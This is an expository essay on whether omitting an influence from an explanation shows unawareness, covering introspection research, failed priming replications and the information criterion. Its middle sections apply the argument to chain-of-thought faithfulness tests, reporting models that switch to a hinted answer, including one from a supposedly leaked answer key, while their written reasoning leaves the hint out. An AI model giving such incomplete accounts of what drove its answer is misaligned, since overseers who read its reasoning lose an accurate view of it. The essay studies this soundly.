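# Whether failing to mention an influence shows that a person or a language model was unaware of it

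## The argument from silence to unawareness

People often explain a decision without mentioning something that changed it, and psychologists have often taken the omission as evidence that the person did not know of the influence. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, also leave out influences in the reasoning they write before they answer. Many researchers who study these models take such omissions as evidence that the written reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Both inferences rest on an omission, which can have several causes.

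The best-known human example is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the right-most pair, and none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Anthropic published a similar case in 2025. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to a multiple-choice question, but switched to C when the experimenters added made-up metadata that gave C as the answer. Its written reasoning did not mention the metadata.

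An *influence* is a factor that changed the response, which researchers establish by comparing responses with and without it. An *omission* is a failure to mention the influence in the account of the decision. In a *denial*, the respondent rejects the influence when asked about it. Each case involves an influence and an omission. Virtually all the shoppers also later denied that position had mattered, while the model's reasoning contains only an omission.

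Knowing of an influence also has two parts. *Awareness of the factor* is knowing that the factor was present, for example having noticed the metadata. *Awareness of the effect* is knowing that the factor changed one's own response. Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments distinguishes the two. They had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean-moon", then do a word-association task with prompts such as naming a detergent. Across eight pairs, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the target answer ("Tide" for "ocean-moon") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, so they were aware of the factor. But when the experimenters asked them to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned a pair. They said instead that Tide was well known or that their mothers used it.

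### Nisbett and Wilson's thesis

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from experiments like this one, and from a long review of earlier work, that people have little or no direct introspective access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. Some people do not know that the stimulus was there, some do not know that their response has changed, and some know both but not that the stimulus affected the response. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain themselves by judging how plausible a cause the stimulus would be, using theories largely shared within their culture, rather than by remembering the process. On this view, someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the guests has mostly worked out why people in general enjoy parties.

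A comparison with outsiders gave this proposal its strongest support. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, had subjects read a job applicant's file in which they varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The subjects rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect such ratings. The correlations between the reports and the guesses ranged from .77 to .99. For ratings of intelligence, where the culture has clear rules about what ought to count, the subjects' reports correlated with the true effects at .94, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, at .98. For the other three ratings, the subjects' reports had almost no correlation with the true effects, or a slightly negative one, and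 the outsiders did no better or worse.

Omissions understandably looked like evidence of unawareness at the time. If people had access to the causes of their choices, they should name them more accurately than outsiders could, and should at least sometimes mention an implausible cause such as the position of a stocking. Psychologists had also equated awareness with a correct verbal report, so anyone who failed to report an influence was unaware of it by definition. Nisbett and Wilson made the standard stricter, arguing that a report should count as a sign of awareness only if it was more accurate than an outsider's guess. Under that rule, a correct mention of the influence may not show awareness, but an omission still suggests unawareness. They added that effects such as that of position would be unlikely to persist if people knew of them, because people would correct for them. This assumes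 that people who notice a bias want to correct it and can.

If people answer "why" questions by consulting a theory, as the thesis holds, and do not even try to search their memories, then an omission shows only that they did not search. They might have remembered the influence if they had tried. This weakens any argument that uses the thesis to infer unawareness from omission. The thesis's comparison of people with outside observers is also disputed. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review by two experimental psychologists, call the original claim far too strong and cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could.

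### The inference in five premises

The step from omission to unawareness is rarely written out. Given that a respondent's account leaves out some factor, the argument runs:

1. The factor had an effect on the response.
2. The test asked about the information that did the work.
3. The test could have detected knowledge of that information, if the respondent had it.
4. Nothing led the respondent to withhold it.
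5. The answer reflects what the respondent knew at the time of the decision.
6. Therefore, the respondent was unaware of the influence.

In this argument, an awareness test is any question or task that researchers use to find out whether someone knows of an influence. It can be a loose question such as "Why did you choose that one?"

If all five premises hold, the conclusion is hard to resist. If one fails, it does not follow that the respondent *was* aware. The omission merely loses its force as evidence. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows by how much. An omission multiplies the odds that the respondent was unaware by the ratio

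P(omission | unaware) / P(omission | aware).

Unaware respondents will nearly always leave the factor out (a few may guess it), so the numerator of the ratio is close to 1. The ratio therefore depends mainly on the denominator, which is how often respondents who did know would also leave it out. Premises 2 to 5 amount to the claim that they would rarely do so. If instead four in five of them would, the ratio is at most 1.25, and the omission is almost no evidence of unawareness. Such a figure may be realistic for language models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models mentioned a hint unprompted in about a fifth of trials but almost always confirmed having noticed it when asked afterwards.

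Newell and Shanks list four criteria that an adequate awareness test has to meet:

- Reliability: factors that leave the behaviour itself unaffected, such as a wish to look good, should not affect the test.
- Relevance: the test should target only information relevant to the behaviour.
- Immediacy: the test should come during the behaviour or as soon after it as possible, before forgetting and interference set in.
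- Sensitivity: the test should give the respondent the best conditions for retrieval, for instance the same cues that prompted the behaviour.

These criteria closely match four of the argument's premises. Relevance, which the psychologists Shanks and St. John had earlier called the information criterion, matches premise 2. Sensitivity matches premise 3, reliability premise 4, and immediacy premise 5. Premise 1 has no matching criterion because it concerns the experiment, not the questions asked afterward.

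An experiment can establish premise 1, that the factor had an effect, but researchers have failed to replicate a number of well-known priming studies, in which a subtle cue was supposed to change behaviour without the person's knowledge. If the cue had no effect, there was no influence for the person to be unaware of. A smaller problem is that a real effect may not have influenced everyone who gave the expected answer. In the word-pair experiment, the pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%, so roughly half of the students who gave a target answer after learning the pair would presumably have given it anyway. A student in that half who said "my mother uses Tide" left nothing out. Nisbett and Wilson could estimate how many people a pair had influenced but could not tell which ones. When they asked directly, about a third of the students did say that the words had probably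 affected them. For some target words, though, far more students reported an influence than the pair was estimated to have influenced.

The stockings experiment is the main case in the dispute over premise 2. Newell and Shanks, following an objection from 1978, argue that position affected only the order in which shoppers examined the stockings, so asking shoppers about position missed the actual basis for their choices. The dispute continued in 2025, when the philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* argued that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

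Comparing different kinds of test provides evidence on premise 3. An open question, which respondents answer in their own words, may miss knowledge that a recognition test detects. Newell and Shanks describe studies in which experts and students gave poor accounts of how they weighted information but could pick out their own pattern of weights from among other people's at well above chance.

Nisbett and Wilson themselves raised doubts about the remaining premises. They conceded that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and gave the position effect as an example, which is a problem for premise 4. The shoppers' "worried glance at the interviewer" fits that explanation, but it fits bafflement equally well. They also noted that they questioned subjects seconds or minutes after the response, when the subjects may have forgotten the stimulus, which is a problem for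 premise 5. For language models, premise 4 depends on what training has taught a model to mention or leave out. Premise 5 applies differently to them because a model asked about its earlier reasoning can usually still read the whole conversation, including the hint, so its answer may reflect a fresh reading rather than what it registered the first time.

### What a respondent can be unaware of

The argument's conclusion is ambiguous, because "unaware of the influence" can mean several things. Newell and Shanks distinguish them using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced in the 1950s. In this model, a person cannot directly observe what they want to judge (the criterion), so they combine cues (the "lens") into a judgement. A physician, for example, judges whether a patient has a disease from the patient's symptoms. Newell and Shanks mark five points in this process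 at which awareness could be missing.

| Point | What the person is unaware of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The event or criterion itself | A doctor does not consciously perceive feedback on whether a diagnosis was right |
| B | The relation between a cue and what it predicts | A doctor notices certain symptoms but does not know that they predict an illness |
| C | A cue that the judgement relies on | A diner does not register an option's position on the menu, which affects the choice |
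| D | How the person uses the cues | A doctor sees the features on a mammogram but is mistaken about how they enter into the diagnosis |
| E | Making a judgement at all | A lawyer rejects a potential juror after unconsciously judging that the juror is racially biased |

Someone who is unaware of a cue (C) must also be unaware of using it (D), and arguably of what it predicts (B). The reverse does not hold, since a doctor can see every feature on a mammogram and still be wrong about which ones influenced the diagnosis. In the terms introduced above, a person at C is unaware of the factor, while a person at D may be aware of the factor but is unaware of its effect.

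Newell and Shanks put the shopper at C with the diner, but that placement is questionable. A diner may well not notice where a dish is on the menu, whereas a shopper who has just looked over four pairs of stockings and chosen one almost certainly noticed where it was. Nisbett and Wilson also write that they took care in these studies to ensure that subjects were aware of both the stimulus and their own response. If the shopper was unaware of anything, it was more likely the effect of position on the choice, which belongs at D. Point E is ruled out because the shopper announced a choice, and B is ruled out in practice because the stockings were identical, so position didn't predict quality.

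Claude's switch from answer D to answer C is harder to classify. If the model couldn't report that the metadata was there, the case belongs at point C. If it could report the metadata but not the metadata's effect on its answer, the case belongs at point D. If it could report both but didn't, the case belongs at none of the five points. The omission is the same in all three situations, but a follow-up question after the answer can help distinguish them. Asking whether the model noticed the metadata tests only for point C, so a "yes" would leave point D possible.

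Being unaware at one point also does not make the whole decision unconscious. A shopper who did not know that position mattered may still have compared the stockings deliberately. In a commentary on the review, the psychologists Baumeister, Vohs and Masicampo agree with its criticism of researchers who infer from one unconscious step that the whole decision was unconscious, but they insist that finding even one such step is a real contribution.

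### The same inference applied to language models

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones, and safety researchers read them for signs of behaviour that the answer alone would not reveal. This works only if influences on the answer tend to appear in the text. To test whether they do, researchers give a model the same question with and without a hint, meaning added material that points to one answer. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam, then checking whether the student admits using it.

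Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives the clearest account of the procedure, which he applied to 12 reasoning models with openly available weights and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Give the model the plain question and record its answer, a_base.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a target answer, a_target, and record the new answer, a_hint.
3. Count the hint as an influence only if a_hint differs from a_base and equals a_target.
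4. In those cases only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Young used six kinds of hint. One stated that a Stanford professor believed the target answer was right, and another that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Others placed the answer in metadata tags, described what an automated grader expected, or presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth added no text but reordered the options to put the target first. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could not reach it just by answering more accurately. Out of 35,856 hinted runs, 10,276 met the test in step 3.

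*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the same design more formally. The model writes a chain of thought c from an input x, then an answer y given both. The experimenter then puts a hint h before x, pointing to an option chosen at random from those the model did not pick the first time. When the new answer matches the hint, the new chain of thought scores 1 if it contains the hint's content, in any wording, and 0 otherwise.

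This design provides stronger evidence for premise 1 than any available for people. A shopper asked to choose again has already chosen once, but a model can answer the same question again with no memory of the first run, so researchers can look for an influence in a single case and not only in group averages. Still, any change to a prompt can alter an answer that the model was unsure of. If the new answer is equally likely to be any of the three other options, it will match the hint a third of the time and be mistaken for the hint's influence. Step 3 also misses hints that only made a model surer of the answer it had already given.

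The larger difference is in what researchers conclude from an omission. Psychologists following Nisbett and Wilson infer that the person did not know about the influence. Anthropic found that its models left out the hint in most of the cases where it had changed their answer, and concluded that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". Hiding something requires knowing about it, so Anthropic's conclusion assumes the awareness that the psychologists rule out. Zaman and Srivastava favour the explanation that a chain of thought omits some of what mattered because it has to compress a computation spread across a large network into a short piece of prose. On their view, a missing hint may show only that the account is incomplete.

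Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is raw subjective experience, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, deliberate decisions and verbal report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own internal states, allows that its results could count as evidence for a form of access consciousness but states that they do not directly bear on subjective experience. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious. The tests described above do not depend on settling that question. Calling a model aware of a hint means that information about the hint was available for the model to report, and implies nothing about experience. This requires more than the information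 being present somewhere in the model's internal activations, because information can be there, and even shape the answer, without being available for the model to put into words.

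## Whether there was an influence at all: the failed priming replications

The first premise of the argument is that the factor changed the response, and social psychologists long thought they had plenty of evidence for such effects. Hundreds of experiments tested whether incidental cues, such as a few words in a puzzle, alter what people do next, and most of the famous ones reported that they do. When independent laboratories repeated some of these experiments, they found almost no effect.

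### From priming words to priming behaviour

Priming means that exposure to one thing makes related ideas come to mind more readily. For example, people recognise the word "doctor" faster after seeing "nurse". Behaviour priming, often called social priming, is the more ambitious claim that these ideas also affect what people do. Researchers have reported that people primed with "cheetah" pick up a questionnaire faster, that people primed with "politician" become more long-winded, and that people primed with "superhero" volunteer more of their time. The usual explanation is a link between perception and behaviour. On this account, words about old age make people think of old people, and then of slowness, so they slow down.

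Some proponents of priming make unawareness part of its definition. In a passage quoted in *Priming Intelligent Behavior* (Shanks, Newell and colleagues, 2013), Bargh and Huang defined priming as something that happens without people knowing, then or later, that the cue has influenced them. But whether a cue changes behaviour is a separate question from whether the person knows about it, and an experiment can answer one without addressing the other.

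Cognitive psychologists had reason to doubt the behaviour studies from the start. In ordinary priming, the benefit of having read a word may disappear when the font changes, and subliminal effects, when they replicate at all, tend to last less than a second. For the behaviour studies to be right, reading words had to change how people walked, and the effect had to last for minutes.

### Old age and walking speed

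The psychologists Bargh, Chen and Burrows published the most famous case in 1996. Participants unscrambled sets of words to form sentences. One group's sets included words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo", while the other group's were neutral. When the participants thought the study was over, an accomplice in the hallway secretly timed their walk with a stopwatch. The primed group walked more slowly. The two versions of the experiment had 60 participants in total.

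Bargh's team checked whether participants knew what had happened by using a *funnel debriefing*, a series of questions that begins with the general purpose of the study and grows more specific. They asked what the study was for, whether the participant suspected a different purpose, whether the words had anything to do with one another, how the words might have influenced behaviour, and whether the participant had noticed any connection with age. Only one of 19 participants showed awareness. Later authors disagree about what the other 18 were unaware of. Newell and Shanks say it was the relation between the words and old people, which is the factor. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, say it was the influence of the words, which is the effect, and complain that the original report is unclear on this point.

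A few open questions at the end of a session are a weak awareness check for other reasons too. Newell and Shanks point out that only the question about age bears on whether participants had noticed the theme, and that mixing it with questions about the study's purpose adds noise. Bargh's team also did not report the answers by group, so readers cannot tell whether primed participants answered differently from the rest. With 19 people, even a good test would have had little power to detect partial awareness.

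Researchers also use funnel debriefing to identify and exclude participants who have guessed the hypothesis. Guessing the hypothesis differs from noticing an influence on oneself, since a participant can work out what the study is testing without having been affected, or can feel a change without having any theory about the study. Open questions also make it easy to say nothing. One later version of the debriefing, used in a study of "professor" priming, tells participants that they may type "no idea", and those who want to leave have little reason to write more.

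Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment in Brussels with 120 students, twice the original number. They replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors and sealed the word task in an envelope so that the experimenter did not know which version a participant had. The primed students took 6.27 seconds to walk the 9.75 metres and the unprimed students took 6.39 seconds. This difference was well within chance and opposite in direction to the original result.

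In a second experiment, with 50 new participants, the researchers manipulated what the experimenters believed. They told five of the ten experimenters that primed participants would walk more slowly, and the other five that they would walk faster. Each experimenter was briefed for an hour, and the first person each one tested was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters knew who had received the old-age words. They also timed the walks by hand because they believed the sensors were unreliable.

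| What experimenters expected of primed participants | Sensor time, primed and unprimed | Stopwatch time, primed and unprimed |
|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | 6.95 s and 6.52 s | 7.25 s and 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | 6.07 s and 6.01 s | 5.80 s and 6.43 s |

The sensors showed primed participants walking more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. The stopwatch times showed them walking faster when the experimenter expected that, but this was a timing error. The error is less damaging to the 1996 study than it looks, because Bargh's accomplice did not know who had been primed. However, the person who handed out the word task may have known, and could have treated the two groups differently.

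Doyen and colleagues concluded that priming is real but needs support from the experimenter's behaviour. They argued that expectations alone cannot explain the results, since primed participants did not walk faster than unprimed ones when the experimenter expected them to. The argument is reasonable, but everyone tested by those experimenters walked faster, averaging 6.04 seconds against 6.75 for the others, so the expectation somehow affected them. With ten experimenters and about 25 participants in each group, the experiment is too small to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the people administering them. It does show that a walking-speed effect can depend on something other than the words.

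In their first experiment, nobody reported anything unusual about the sentences, and only four of the 60 primed students said that they concerned old people. Yet when asked to choose among pictures of an athlete, an Arab person, a disabled person and an elderly person, the primed group picked the elderly person more often than chance. So at least some of them had registered the theme, and it had not slowed them down. When asked, 96% of participants saw no link between the sentences and how they walked. Bargh's team would have counted that answer as evidence of unawareness, but in this experiment it was correct.

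In the second experiment, the primed participants who had slowed down tended to report walking more slowly than usual. But 95% of all primed participants again saw no link between the sentences and their walking speed, and nobody asked them about the experimenter.

### Professors and soccer hooligans

In 1998 the psychologists Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that thinking about professors makes people better at trivia. Participants spent a few minutes imagining a typical professor or a typical soccer hooligan and listing that person's behaviour, lifestyle and appearance. They then took a general-knowledge test that they believed was part of a separate study. In the best-known comparison, the professor group did 13% better. The four original experiments had roughly 10 to 32 people per group. Their effect sizes (*d*, the difference between group averages in standard deviations) were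 between 0.83 and 1.35, which is very large for a task that took only a few minutes.

Participants who had just written about professors for five minutes knew they had done so. They could only have been unaware of any effect the writing had on their scores.

Shanks and colleagues originally wanted to study that, using more sensitive awareness measures than earlier researchers had. But in nine experiments with 475 participants, following the original procedure and several published variants, they found that the priming never made a significant difference. In the largest experiment, with 50 people per group, the professor group answered 40.5% of the questions correctly and the hooligan group 39.6% (*d* = 0.11). That experiment alone had a 99% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.8.

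A failure to find an effect can be inconclusive, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which here is the probability of the data if there is no effect divided by their probability if there is one. Across all the experiments it was 12.1. A reader who first thought the effect ten times more likely to be real than not should now think it slightly more likely to be absent. The exact figure depends on which effect sizes one assumes are plausible, but the researchers preferred a conventional distribution that makes weak assumptions about them.

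A 2017 analysis of the published professor studies, however, found evidence of an effect. It examined the distribution of the studies' significant p-values, because real effects produce many very small ones. By then, the failed replications had led sceptics to ask for researchers who would submit their own work to a direct replication, and Dijksterhuis had volunteered.

In *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018), forty laboratories in 19 countries followed one protocol, which Dijksterhuis had helped to develop, with the analysis fixed in advance. Twenty-three met the requirement of at least 25 men and 25 women in each condition, giving 4,493 participants. The professor group outscored the hooligan group by 0.14%, which is less than a twentieth of one question on a 30-question test.

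At the end, a funnel debriefing asked participants whether they believed that thinking about a professor or hooligan had affected their performance. As far as anyone can tell, it had not. (An average effect of zero could hide some people who improved and others who got worse, but nothing in the results suggests this.) Some participants in Shanks and colleagues' experiments mistakenly reported an influence. A few of those who had listed the attributes of hooligans said that doing so had helped them concentrate and do better on the test.

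### The defenders' replies

Defenders of priming have offered several reasons why a real effect might fail to replicate. One is that the replicators changed the materials, perhaps making the general-knowledge questions too hard or the priming too weak. Shanks and colleagues checked whether their test could detect a change in performance by paying some participants 20 pence per correct answer. Scores rose from 38.6% to 44.5% (*d* = 0.63), which showed that it could. They also note that the published successes came from very different procedures, from nine minutes of writing to a list of three attributes. An effect that appears under such varied procedures should also appear with a new set of questions. In the 2018 project, Dijksterhuis reviewed the questions himself, which makes the objection hard to sustain for that project.

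Another reply is that the effect depends on moderators, conditions that switch it on or off. Before the 2018 project, Dijksterhuis and two colleagues had rerun the study twice and found that men showed the effect (9.3% and 7.6%) while women did not (0.3% and −0.3%). The laboratories therefore recruited enough men and women to test this, and gender made no difference. Other researchers had proposed that priming raises or lowers scores depending on whether people compare themselves with the professor, whether the professor belongs to their own group, or whether they think of themselves as independent of others. Shanks and colleagues tested all three and found no effect.

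The record on the last of these is discouraging. In one published study, the predicted pattern appeared for moderately difficult questions but not for difficult ones. When the same team repeated the study, they found the reverse. Researchers who can choose which questions to analyse after seeing the answers will find patterns like this quite often, without intending to mislead.

A moderator that nobody has identified is harder to rule out, as is the related suggestion that effects depend on the population and its culture. Both can still be tested, because if hidden conditions produced an effect in some places but not in others, results would vary between laboratories by more than chance. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, looked for such variation among 52 replications by researchers who had no part in the original studies.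 They found virtually none beyond sampling error, and the effects clustered around zero. A moderator could explain this only if it had prevented the effect in all 52 replications.

Some defenders suggest that replicators lack the original researchers' skill. More than 160 people worked on those 52 replications, so the skill would have to be very rare. Others suspect that replicators can also choose methods that are likely to fail, and that journals now prefer failures. These concerns largely don't apply to the 2018 project, because its protocol was public, its analysis scripts were written before the data were collected, and its organisers committed to reporting the results whatever they were.

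Defenders could also concede that the effect is much smaller than first reported. Shanks and colleagues argue that this does little to defend professor priming. If the true effect were around 0.2, studies as small as the published ones would have detected it only once or twice. Since most of the published studies report successes, many failures must then have gone unreported, which is a reason to distrust the published results.

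### What the meta-analyses found

Behaviour priming looks better supported in meta-analyses, which pool many studies to estimate an average effect. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, in *On Priming Action*, combined 352 effects of action-related words and found an average of about 0.33 to 0.35, with what they judged to be minimal publication bias. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 862 effects from 351 studies on topics ranging from religion to money. They found an average of 0.37 and concluded that priming "is a real psychological phenomenon".

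Journals favour significant results, so the average effect across the available studies will be too high. In this collection, the effect averaged 0.39 in published reports and 0.26 in unpublished ones. Dai and colleagues applied several corrections for this bias, and the estimate depends heavily on which correction a reader trusts.

| Correction | Assumption or method | Corrected *d* |
|---|---|---|
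| None | The available studies are representative | 0.37 |
| PEESE | Estimates the result of a perfectly precise study from how effects grow with sampling variance | 0.29 |
| Selection model, severe two-tailed bias | Studies tend to stay unpublished unless significant in either direction | 0.27 |
| PET | Like PEESE, but uses the standard error instead of the variance | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity analysis, extreme bias | Significant results are 10,000 times as likely to be published | 0.14 |
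| Selection model, severe one-tailed bias | Studies tend to stay unpublished unless significant in the predicted direction | 0.03 |

All but the last of these corrected estimates, 0.03, differ significantly from zero. Dai and colleagues set that one aside because their data include effects in both directions, which they take to mean that significant reversals also get published. They have some grounds for this, since priming researchers have published reversals and built theories on them. But a team that predicts an increase and finds a decrease may well leave the study unpublished. If so, the 0.03 deserves more weight than they give it. However, the estimate from their preferred sensitivity analysis, which unlike the selection models allows for several effects from one study, stayed above zero even under severe one-tailed bias.

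Dai and colleagues also compared preregistered studies, in which researchers recorded their plans before collecting data, with the rest. The preregistered effects averaged 0.02. They call this too little evidence to be decisive, and on its own it is, because there were only 13 such effects, from three reports, and the margin of error runs from −0.20 to 0.24.

An average also doesn't show how much the individual effects differ. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the meta-analysis for giving no prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall. A rough calculation from the variances that Dai and colleagues report gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 between true effects and a prediction interval from about −0.4 to 1.15. Because that interval includes negative values, someone planning a new priming experiment could not safely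 predict even the direction of the result.

Mac Giolla and colleagues pooled only close replications, which follow the original method as exactly as possible. They found 70, covering 49 findings. The replications had 30,372 participants in total, compared with 3,087 in the original studies. The results depended almost entirely on who ran the replication. Of the 18 attempts whose team included at least one of the original authors, 12 succeeded, and the average effect was 0.40. None of the other 52 attempts succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.03.

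That gap has more than one possible explanation, but only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, which suggests that flexible analysis explains more of it than skill does. This review appeared after Dai and colleagues', but its main search dates from 2020, so it isn't based on newer literature. The two reviews disagree because they rely on different kinds of study. Independent replications are the better guide to whether a particular cue works, because the original researchers' hopes and journals' preference for positive results had little chance to influence them.

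### No effect, or an effect people know about

Critics of claims about unconscious influence often cite failed replications alongside poor awareness tests, which makes it easy to confuse what each one shows. A failed replication is evidence that a cue did not change behaviour, but not that people know about the cues that do affect them. If a better awareness test shows that people knew of a cue, the cue may still have affected them.

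The same confusion can work in favour of priming. Even if Dai and colleagues are right that the average effect is real, about 84% of the effects they collected came from visible cues, and only 38% came from studies with a funnel debriefing. As Replication Index argues, nobody disputes that a cue people notice can influence them, so a positive average across such studies does not establish influence outside awareness. For the studies without a debriefing, Dai and colleagues reason that participants probably did not guess the hypothesis because priming is subtle, but this assumes much of what a test of awareness is meant to establish.

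There is better evidence that priming does not work only on people who have seen through the experiment. Effects were about as large in studies with a funnel debriefing (0.37) as in those without (0.36), and about as large for subliminal cues (0.41) as for visible ones (0.36). If priming worked only on people who had seen through the experiment, screening them out should have shrunk the effect. This evidence would be stronger if funnel debriefing were a sensitive screen, and publication bias could have inflated all four figures.

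The failed replications also count only against the effects that researchers have tested. Independent teams had examined 35 of the findings in Mac Giolla and colleagues' review, and they may have picked ones they already doubted. Priming of word recognition, in which reading "nurse" helps people recognize "doctor", is a different phenomenon. So is people's tendency to choose the right-most pair of stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. The word pairs in their other experiment changed which word came to mind, which is much closer to the "nurse" and "doctor" effect than to a change in walking speed. Each claimed influence needs its own comparison, just as a language model's switch to a hinted answer needs comparing with how often it switches when asked again without the hint. For walking speed and professor priming, the evidence of an effect is weak enough that participants' failure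 to mention an influence needs no explanation.

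## Whether the test asked about the right influence: the information criterion

An experimenter who varies one feature of a task and sees participants' behavior change will naturally ask them about that feature. But they may have responded to something else that changed with it. If so, they will fail the awareness test no matter how well they know their own reasons.

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, gave a rule for avoiding this mistake. They were reviewing claims about implicit learning, which is learning something without being aware of what is learned. Their *information criterion* requires that, before concluding that people are unaware of learned information that is influencing their behaviour, researchers be able to establish that the information they are testing for "is indeed the information responsible for performance changes".

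Suppose an experimenter sets up a task that people can do better if they learn some information, I. They improve, but when the experimenter asks about I, they know nothing of it. They have learned something different, I*, which is enough to explain the improvement. The experimenter ignores whatever they say about I* and wrongly concludes that knowledge outside their awareness guided them. People who know what guided them will leave out I about as often as people who don't, so the omission is hardly evidence either way.

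### Correlated hypotheses

The psychologists Adams (1957) and Dulany (1961) had already described a closely related problem, which they called *correlated hypotheses*. A participant can be wrong about the experimenter's rule but hold a theory that leads to much the same behaviour as the rule.

Dulany's case came from verbal conditioning. In several experiments of the 1950s, people said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after each word of a certain kind, such as a plural noun. The speakers began to say more plural nouns, although they apparently could not say what prompted the murmur. Dulany showed that they had a theory that the experimenter wanted each word to come from the same category as the one before.

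Suppose an experimenter murmurs "umhmm" after plural nouns, and a speaker who hears it after saying "emeralds" guesses that it rewards staying in the same category. The speaker will then probably name another gemstone, such as "rubies", which is also plural and earns another murmur. Switching categories would have made a plural less likely. The murmurs therefore keep seeming to confirm the speaker's theory, and the speaker says more plural nouns without ever thinking about plurals. If asked what earned the murmur, the speaker would say it was staying in the same category. That answer is wrong about the experimenter's rule, but it correctly describes how the speaker was choosing words, which is all that matters for whether the speaker knew what was guiding them.

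Critics who propose a different influence need evidence for it too. In 1991 the psychologist Svartdal played people short trains of 4 to 17 clicks and told them that they would get feedback for pressing a button the same number of times. The feedback actually depended on how fast they pressed. People sped up or slowed down as the feedback required, but their questionnaire answers gave no sign that they knew speed mattered. Shanks and St. John suggest that people might have learned to rest their hand in a position that happened to make them press at the right speed. They admit that this explanation is after the fact. Dulany had shown that participants held the theory about categories, whereas the hand position is only a possibility, so it is a much weaker reason to doubt Svartdal's conclusion.

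### Predicting where a target will appear

Lewicki and colleagues published one of the most widely cited studies of implicit learning in 1987. The target, the digit 6, appeared in quadrant A, B, C or D of a computer screen, and participants pressed the matching button as fast as they could. In each set of seven trials, the target appeared alone on the first six. On the seventh, participants had to search for it in a display of 36 digits.

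The target's locations on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its location on trial 7. For example, if those locations were C, A, D and B, the target would appear in A on trial 7. People found the target faster and faster over 4,608 of these search trials. They slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules to put the target in the diagonally opposite quadrant, so the improvement did not come only from general practice. In a second experiment, one set of trials in three had a random final location, and the rule change affected only the sets that followed the rules.

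No participant could state any of the rules, or even say which four of the six earlier trials mattered. To count as aware, a participant had to report at least one complete sequence, meaning the four relevant locations and the location that followed on trial 7.

As Shanks and St. John point out, people could get faster without learning a complete sequence. The target's location on trial 6 was enough to help predict its location on trial 7. If the target was in A on trial 6, it was twice as likely to be in A or D on trial 7 as in B or C. Someone who had learned only this, and looked in A and D first, would find the target there two times in three, rather than the one in two expected by chance. If people search one quadrant at a time, this shortens the average search by 13%, from 2.5 quadrants to about 2.2. Knowing the location on trial 4 as well would help more. Learning such fragments could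 also explain why people slowed down after the rule change, provided the change moved the target away from the quadrants they had come to favour.

A participant who said "after A, it usually turns up in A or D" would have been reporting something true and useful, but Lewicki's team would have scored them as unaware. Whether any participants could have said this is unknown, because the researchers did not give credit for it. (They also asked for the sequences without showing the screen or the earlier displays, which may have made even fragments hard to recall.)

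A 1994 experiment directly tested this kind of alternative, using a simpler task in which a ten-step sequence of locations, DBCACBDCBA, repeated many times. Earlier researchers had found that people who could not report the sequence still sped up more than people who saw random locations, and had taken this as evidence of unconscious knowledge of the sequence. But the sequence contains B and C three times each, and A and D only twice, so people could speed up just by preparing for the more common locations. The new experiment therefore added a group who saw an irregular series with the same frequencies. People who had seen the sequence but could not report it sped up no more than this group. They had probably learned how often each location occurred, which nobody had asked them about.

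Shanks and St. John say that Stadler's 1989 replication of Lewicki's experiment met the information criterion. Simple conditioning experiments meet it easily. In one by Lovibond, people saw slides of flowers or mushrooms, one of which came before an electric shock, and moved a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock. The only relationship to learn was between the slide and the shock, and the pointer measured knowledge of it. People who showed no awareness of this relationship also showed no stronger bodily response to the slide that signalled the shock.

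### Rules and their by-products

When experimenters generate their materials from a rule, the materials also contain simpler regularities, and people who respond correctly may have learned those instead of the rule. In a classic 1967 experiment, the psychologist Reber had people memorise strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar, a diagram of which letters may follow which. They then correctly classified 79% of new strings as fitting the grammar or not, but could not state its rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules unconsciously.

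People who studied the strings may have learned something much simpler than the rules, such as which pairs of letters were common. *Implicit Learning* (Perruchet, 2008) describes an experiment in which some people studied only the letter pairs that made up the strings. They could not have learned any higher-level rules from the pairs, but they judged new strings about as well as people who had studied whole strings. People who studied whole strings could also recognise the pairs. When shown 25 pairs from the strings mixed with new pairs, they rated only three of the 25 as less familiar than any of the new ones.

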